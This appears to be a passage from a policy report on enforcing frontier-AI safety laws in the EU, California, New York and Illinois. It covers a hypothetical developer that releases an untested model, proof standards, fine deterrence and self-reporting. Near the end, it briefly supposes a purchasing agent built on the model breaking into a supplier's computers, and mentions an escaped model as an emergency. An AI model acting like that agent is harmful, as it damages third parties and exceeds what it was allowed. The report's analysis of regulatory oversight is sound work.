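Suppose a company that builds laboratory software on Developer A's model complains to the AI Office in late April 2027 that the model doesn't match its published test results. The office should ask Developer A that same day to preserve its records. Neither the Commission's procedural regulation nor the state acts mention preservation orders. But a developer that deletes its test logs after receiving such a request will find it hard to argue that the deletion was routine, and American courts can penalise a company for destroying evidence when it expects a lawsuit.

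The office can then begin a structured dialogue with the developer or go straight to a formal request. It can request the documentation that the AI Act requires and any additional information necessary to assess compliance (RGPD, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). Here, it would ask for the test log, the release approval and the fingerprints of the tested and released files.

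If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can demand access to the model. Its decision must specify the technical means of access and a time limit. Access can include the source code, the weights and the computers that run the model, and Developer A has to remove technical limits that would materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make Developer A switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. This protects the test questions, but those logs could have settled a later dispute, so the evaluators should keep their own.

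The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work. In judging their independence, it must consider any contracts they had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months. That could complicate the appointment of METR or Apollo Research, whose staff have been working inside developers under such agreements. The rule doesn't automatically exclude them, but the Commission may have to choose between experts with more experience and experts with more independence.

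If there is an urgent risk of serious damage, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it finishes the case. It can do this on a "prima facie finding", meaning that the evidence points to a breach at first sight.

Before imposing a fine, the regulator must send Developer A its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages, plus annexes. The company receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with business secrets removed. A few named lawyers and technical experts from outside the company can normally see the whole file unredacted, except for the authorities' confidential and internal documents, but they can't pass on what they read.

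This arrangement lets Developer A challenge a cloud provider's records without learning the provider's secrets. But it could endanger an employee who supplied evidence, because even a redacted message may reveal who wrote it. In exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold a document if disclosing it would harm the person who supplied it more than it would help the defence.

In the American states, the developer makes its defence in court. The attorney general has to show that a breach more likely than not occurred, which is the usual standard in civil cases. The European regulation sets no standard of proof for a fine, but a developer can challenge the decision before the EU's courts.

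### Four findings that need different proof

A regulator can easily describe four different problems as "Developer A failed to test its model properly".

| Finding | Example | What the regulator has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Missing record | Developer A has no log of its biological test | That it had a duty to keep the log, or that other evidence shows the test never took place |
| Error | Staff tested one file and released another by mistake | Which file they tested, which they released, and that the framework required the two to match |
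| Competent disagreement | Developer A's test gave 12% and the auditor's gave 24% | That Developer A's method broke a specific promise |
| False statement | The company's report says "we tested the released version" | That this was materially false or misleading; a court might also require proof that the good-faith exception doesn't apply |

A missing log is often weaker evidence of a skipped test than it looks. Suppose companies skip 5% of the tests they promise and lose the logs of 10% of the tests they run. Out of 1,000 promised tests, 50 would have no log because they were skipped, and 95 of the other 950 would have no log because it was lost. Only 50 of the 145 missing logs, or 34%, would be due to skipped tests, which isn't enough to prove a breach.

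Suppose the system that assigns chips to jobs has no entry for the test either, and also loses 10% of its entries, for reasons unrelated to the losses in the first record. Only about 10 of the tests that took place would be missing from both records, so the chance that the company skipped the test rises to about 84%. If one computer crash could have erased both records, the second missing entry raises that chance by much less.

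An error is easier to prove. SB 53 penalises a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" and doesn't require the state to show intent. If the fingerprints differ and the framework required Developer A to test the version it planned to release, an honest mix-up is still a breach. The company's honesty mainly affects the size of the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

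A disagreement between competent testers shouldn't by itself lead to a penalty, because a developer that tested as it promised can't be blamed each time a better test later gives a different result. The disagreement may still justify a safety measure. ARI proposes that a developer halt further development or deployment while the adequacy of a safeguard is in dispute. This is sensible when the possible harm is severe and the dispute is likely to be short. Otherwise, a regulator could stop a product for months merely by disagreeing with its developer.

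In AGORA's text of SB 53, the good-faith exception covers a false statement only if the statement was also reasonable, so an honest but careless one isn't protected. Developer A's head of safety said he thought the extra training had changed only the model's tone. Even if a court believed him, the state could argue that a reasonable company would have compared two fingerprints before telling the public that it had tested the released version. The act doesn't specify which side must prove that the exception applies.

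### Choosing a remedy and checking the repair

The first remedy should deal with the danger. Developer A should test the model that customers are using and withdraw it if it scores above 20%. It should also change its publication software so that each approval applies to one particular file.

The Commission can demand such steps. The measures listed in the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 91*, range from reducing an identified risk to restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model. The Commission can also make a developer's own commitments legally binding. SB 53 provides only for money penalties when a developer breaks its safety duties, so an attorney general who wants the same result would have to negotiate a settlement or sue under another law.

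A graduated response starts with the mildest measure likely to work and becomes stricter if the company doesn't cooperate. For a first error that Developer A corrected within a week, a published finding and a small fine may be enough. A second release through the same faulty software would justify a much larger fine, and a forged test log should lead to a severe penalty even for a first offense. New York and Illinois partly follow this approach by raising the maximum penalty for "subsequent" violations. But neither act defines that word, so it is unclear whether three breaches that officials discover together count as one first violation and two subsequent ones.

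The regulator can check the repair by repeating the test with the altered dummy model, which the software should now block. The regulator should also check the next two real releases, since staff may have found a way around the new block.

The Commission can reopen a closed case if the company breaks its binding commitments or gave incomplete or misleading information earlier, or if the model's risks change significantly. The Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as an information request, restarts the five years, but the total can't normally exceed ten.

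### What the fines can deter

In the inspection game, a penalty deters a breach when the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught exceeds the gain from the breach. The table applies this rule to the maximum penalties set by law, assuming a 30% chance of being caught and a hypothetical company with a yearly turnover of $20 billion.

| Penalty | Maximum | Largest gain it deters |
|---|---|---|
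| SB 53, one violation | $1 million | $300,000 |
| RAISE Act or SB 315, a later violation | $3 million | $900,000 |
| AI Act, 3% of turnover | $600 million | $180 million |

If releasing a month early is worth $30 million to this company, the maximum European fine would deter it whenever the chance of being caught was above 5%. California's maximum for a single violation wouldn't deter it even if the state caught every breach. If the chance of detection were 30%, California would have to be able to prove 100 separate violations to deter the company.

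Amendments lowered the maximum penalties in both states. California cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis by the state legislature. New York cut its maximums from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. If a developer had a 30% chance of being penalized, even the old $30 million maximum would have deterred only violations that gained it up to $9 million.

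State fines work better for duties that outsiders can easily check. Anyone will notice if a developer in Illinois fails to publish its yearly audit report, so the chance of being caught is close to 100%. If the audit costs $1 million, a first fine of up to $1 million roughly cancels the saving from skipping it, and a later fine of up to $3 million exceeds that saving.

The European figure is also a maximum. If the Commission imposed a tenth of it, the fine would deter only breaches worth up to $18 million to the developer. The Commission also has to prove the breaches it notices. If it noticed 30% of breaches and could prove 60% of those, the chance of a fine would be 18%, and the maximum fine would deter breaches worth up to $108 million.

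The calculation leaves out other costs, and for large developers in the United States these probably matter more than the fine:

- **Court and regulatory orders.** If Developer A earns $5 million a day from a model in Europe, a 30-day restriction costs it $150 million in revenue.
- **Liability.** The New York and Illinois acts give private citizens no right to sue over violations, and National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) reports the same of SB 53, apart from employees' claims over retaliation. But victims can still sue under ordinary liability law, and a proven breach could help them.
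- **Lost contracts.** A hospital or bank may cancel an agreement if a supplier misled it about safety tests.
- **Reputation.** A public finding can drive away customers and staff, though a developer with a much better product than its competitors may lose few of either.

A regulator can't simply add these costs to the fine, because some would follow only from a serious accident. A company that skipped a test on a harmless model might never face a lawsuit or lose a customer.

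### Enforcement so far

As of late 2026, no regulator appears to have announced a penalty under any of the four laws. New York and Illinois cannot yet impose one, because their acts take effect on 1 January 2027.

The Commission's powers took effect on 2 August 2026, and the procedural regulation followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. That month the Commission sent developers requests for information. Such a request doesn't mean that a company has broken the law, but under the AI Act an incomplete or misleading answer can itself lead to a fine.

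The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer-protection law, is conducting an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026. The FTC doesn't enforce the state safety laws, but it could examine some of the same public claims about safety.

California appears to have brought no public case under SB 53's penalty clause. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating the Midas Project's claim about GPT-5.3-Codex. Its November lawsuit against OpenAI relied on older laws, possibly because the state wanted a court to order changes at the company, and SB 53's penalty clause doesn't authorize such orders.

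The federal government may also be intervening without any of these procedures. ARI claims that the Trump administration is "regularly preventing frontier model releases based on unspecified criteria". If so, developers can't easily show that they meet the criteria or challenge a mistaken decision.

ARI would replace this with an emergency power defined by law. A senior official could halt a dangerous activity immediately, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need "substantial evidence" of present or imminent severe harm. This would allow a quick response to an emergency such as an escaped model, while making it hard for an official to block a release for political reasons.

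### Leniency for developers that report themselves

Suppose Developer A discovers in May 2027 that it released an untested model, and nobody outside the company has noticed. If it stays silent, it has a 30% chance of losing $100 million in fines and business, or $30 million on average. Confessing makes financial sense only if it costs less than that, so the penalty discount for companies that confess would have to exceed 70%.

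Too large a discount, however, can make deliberate breaches profitable. If confessing cost only $5 million, Developer A could break the rule on purpose, gain $30 million from the early release, confess and keep $25 million. A regulator can prevent this by making the company give up its gain, and by reserving leniency for unintended breaches that the company reports promptly and corrects. A discount that makes confessing only slightly cheaper than staying silent hardly weakens deterrence, because the company still expects to lose almost as much.

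The state acts include no such discount. They tie penalties to the severity of the violation, so an attorney general could publish a policy on how self-reporting affects the penalty the office requests. They also exempt incident reports from public-records requests and let developers correct them later, which makes early reporting less risky. But the acts don't stop the state from using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it.

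Opponents argue that heavy penalties discourage candour. A company facing a $600 million fine might tell its engineers to put less in writing, or avoid tests that could produce an awkward result. Anthropic's experience with its voluntary policy suggests that firm limits can create such pressure even without fines.

The law should punish concealment more severely than the original mistake. SB 53 does this poorly, because it sets the same $1 million maximum for failing to report an incident as for violating a safety framework. If a developer already expects a fine for the violation, hiding a related incident adds at most another $1 million to its penalty. A higher maximum for concealment would give developers more reason to report early without raising the penalty for honest errors.

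Leniency works best when a company fears that someone else will report its breach first. In competition law, the first cartel member to confess can often escape a fine entirely, so each member has reason to hurry. An AI developer acting alone has no fellow members to worry about, but its employees or outside evaluators might report the breach before it does. Leniency is less useful against a company that avoids looking for problems, since it has nothing to confess. To deal with such companies, regulators need frameworks that require developers to run specific tests.

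### When several authorities have the same case

Developer A's release in April 2027 could concern authorities in California and New York and the European Commission at the same time, and none of them automatically receives the others' evidence. The duty to follow a framework would not yet apply in Illinois.

| | What the authority may share | With whom |
|---|---|---|
| California | Incident reports and reports from covered employees | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |
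| New York | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risk | Other governmental entities |
| Illinois | Incident reports | The legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies |

The New York State Senate's text seems broad enough to include California or the European Commission. California's and Illinois's lists don't clearly include other states, and they omit foreign authorities. This could matter soon after an incident, because New York may receive a report within 72 hours while California waits up to 15 days. New York could warn California in the meantime, but California might have no clear authority to warn New York in a similar situation.

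The Commission has the strongest powers to collect evidence, but it must protect business secrets and can't simply send its file to California. It could publish a decision stating which version Developer A tested and which it released. California's attorney general could then use that decision to identify the same records and request them from the company.

Within Europe, the AI Office and national authorities also have to divide the work. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that AI agents complicate this split and could delay intervention. Suppose a small company builds a purchasing agent on Developer A's model, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers. The fault may lie in the model, which the AI Office supervises, or in the tools and instructions the company added, which a national authority supervises.

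Orrick notes that national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model. The authorities and the Commission should both preserve evidence before deciding who leads the case, because the small company may hold the agent's instructions while Developer A holds the record of what the model did.
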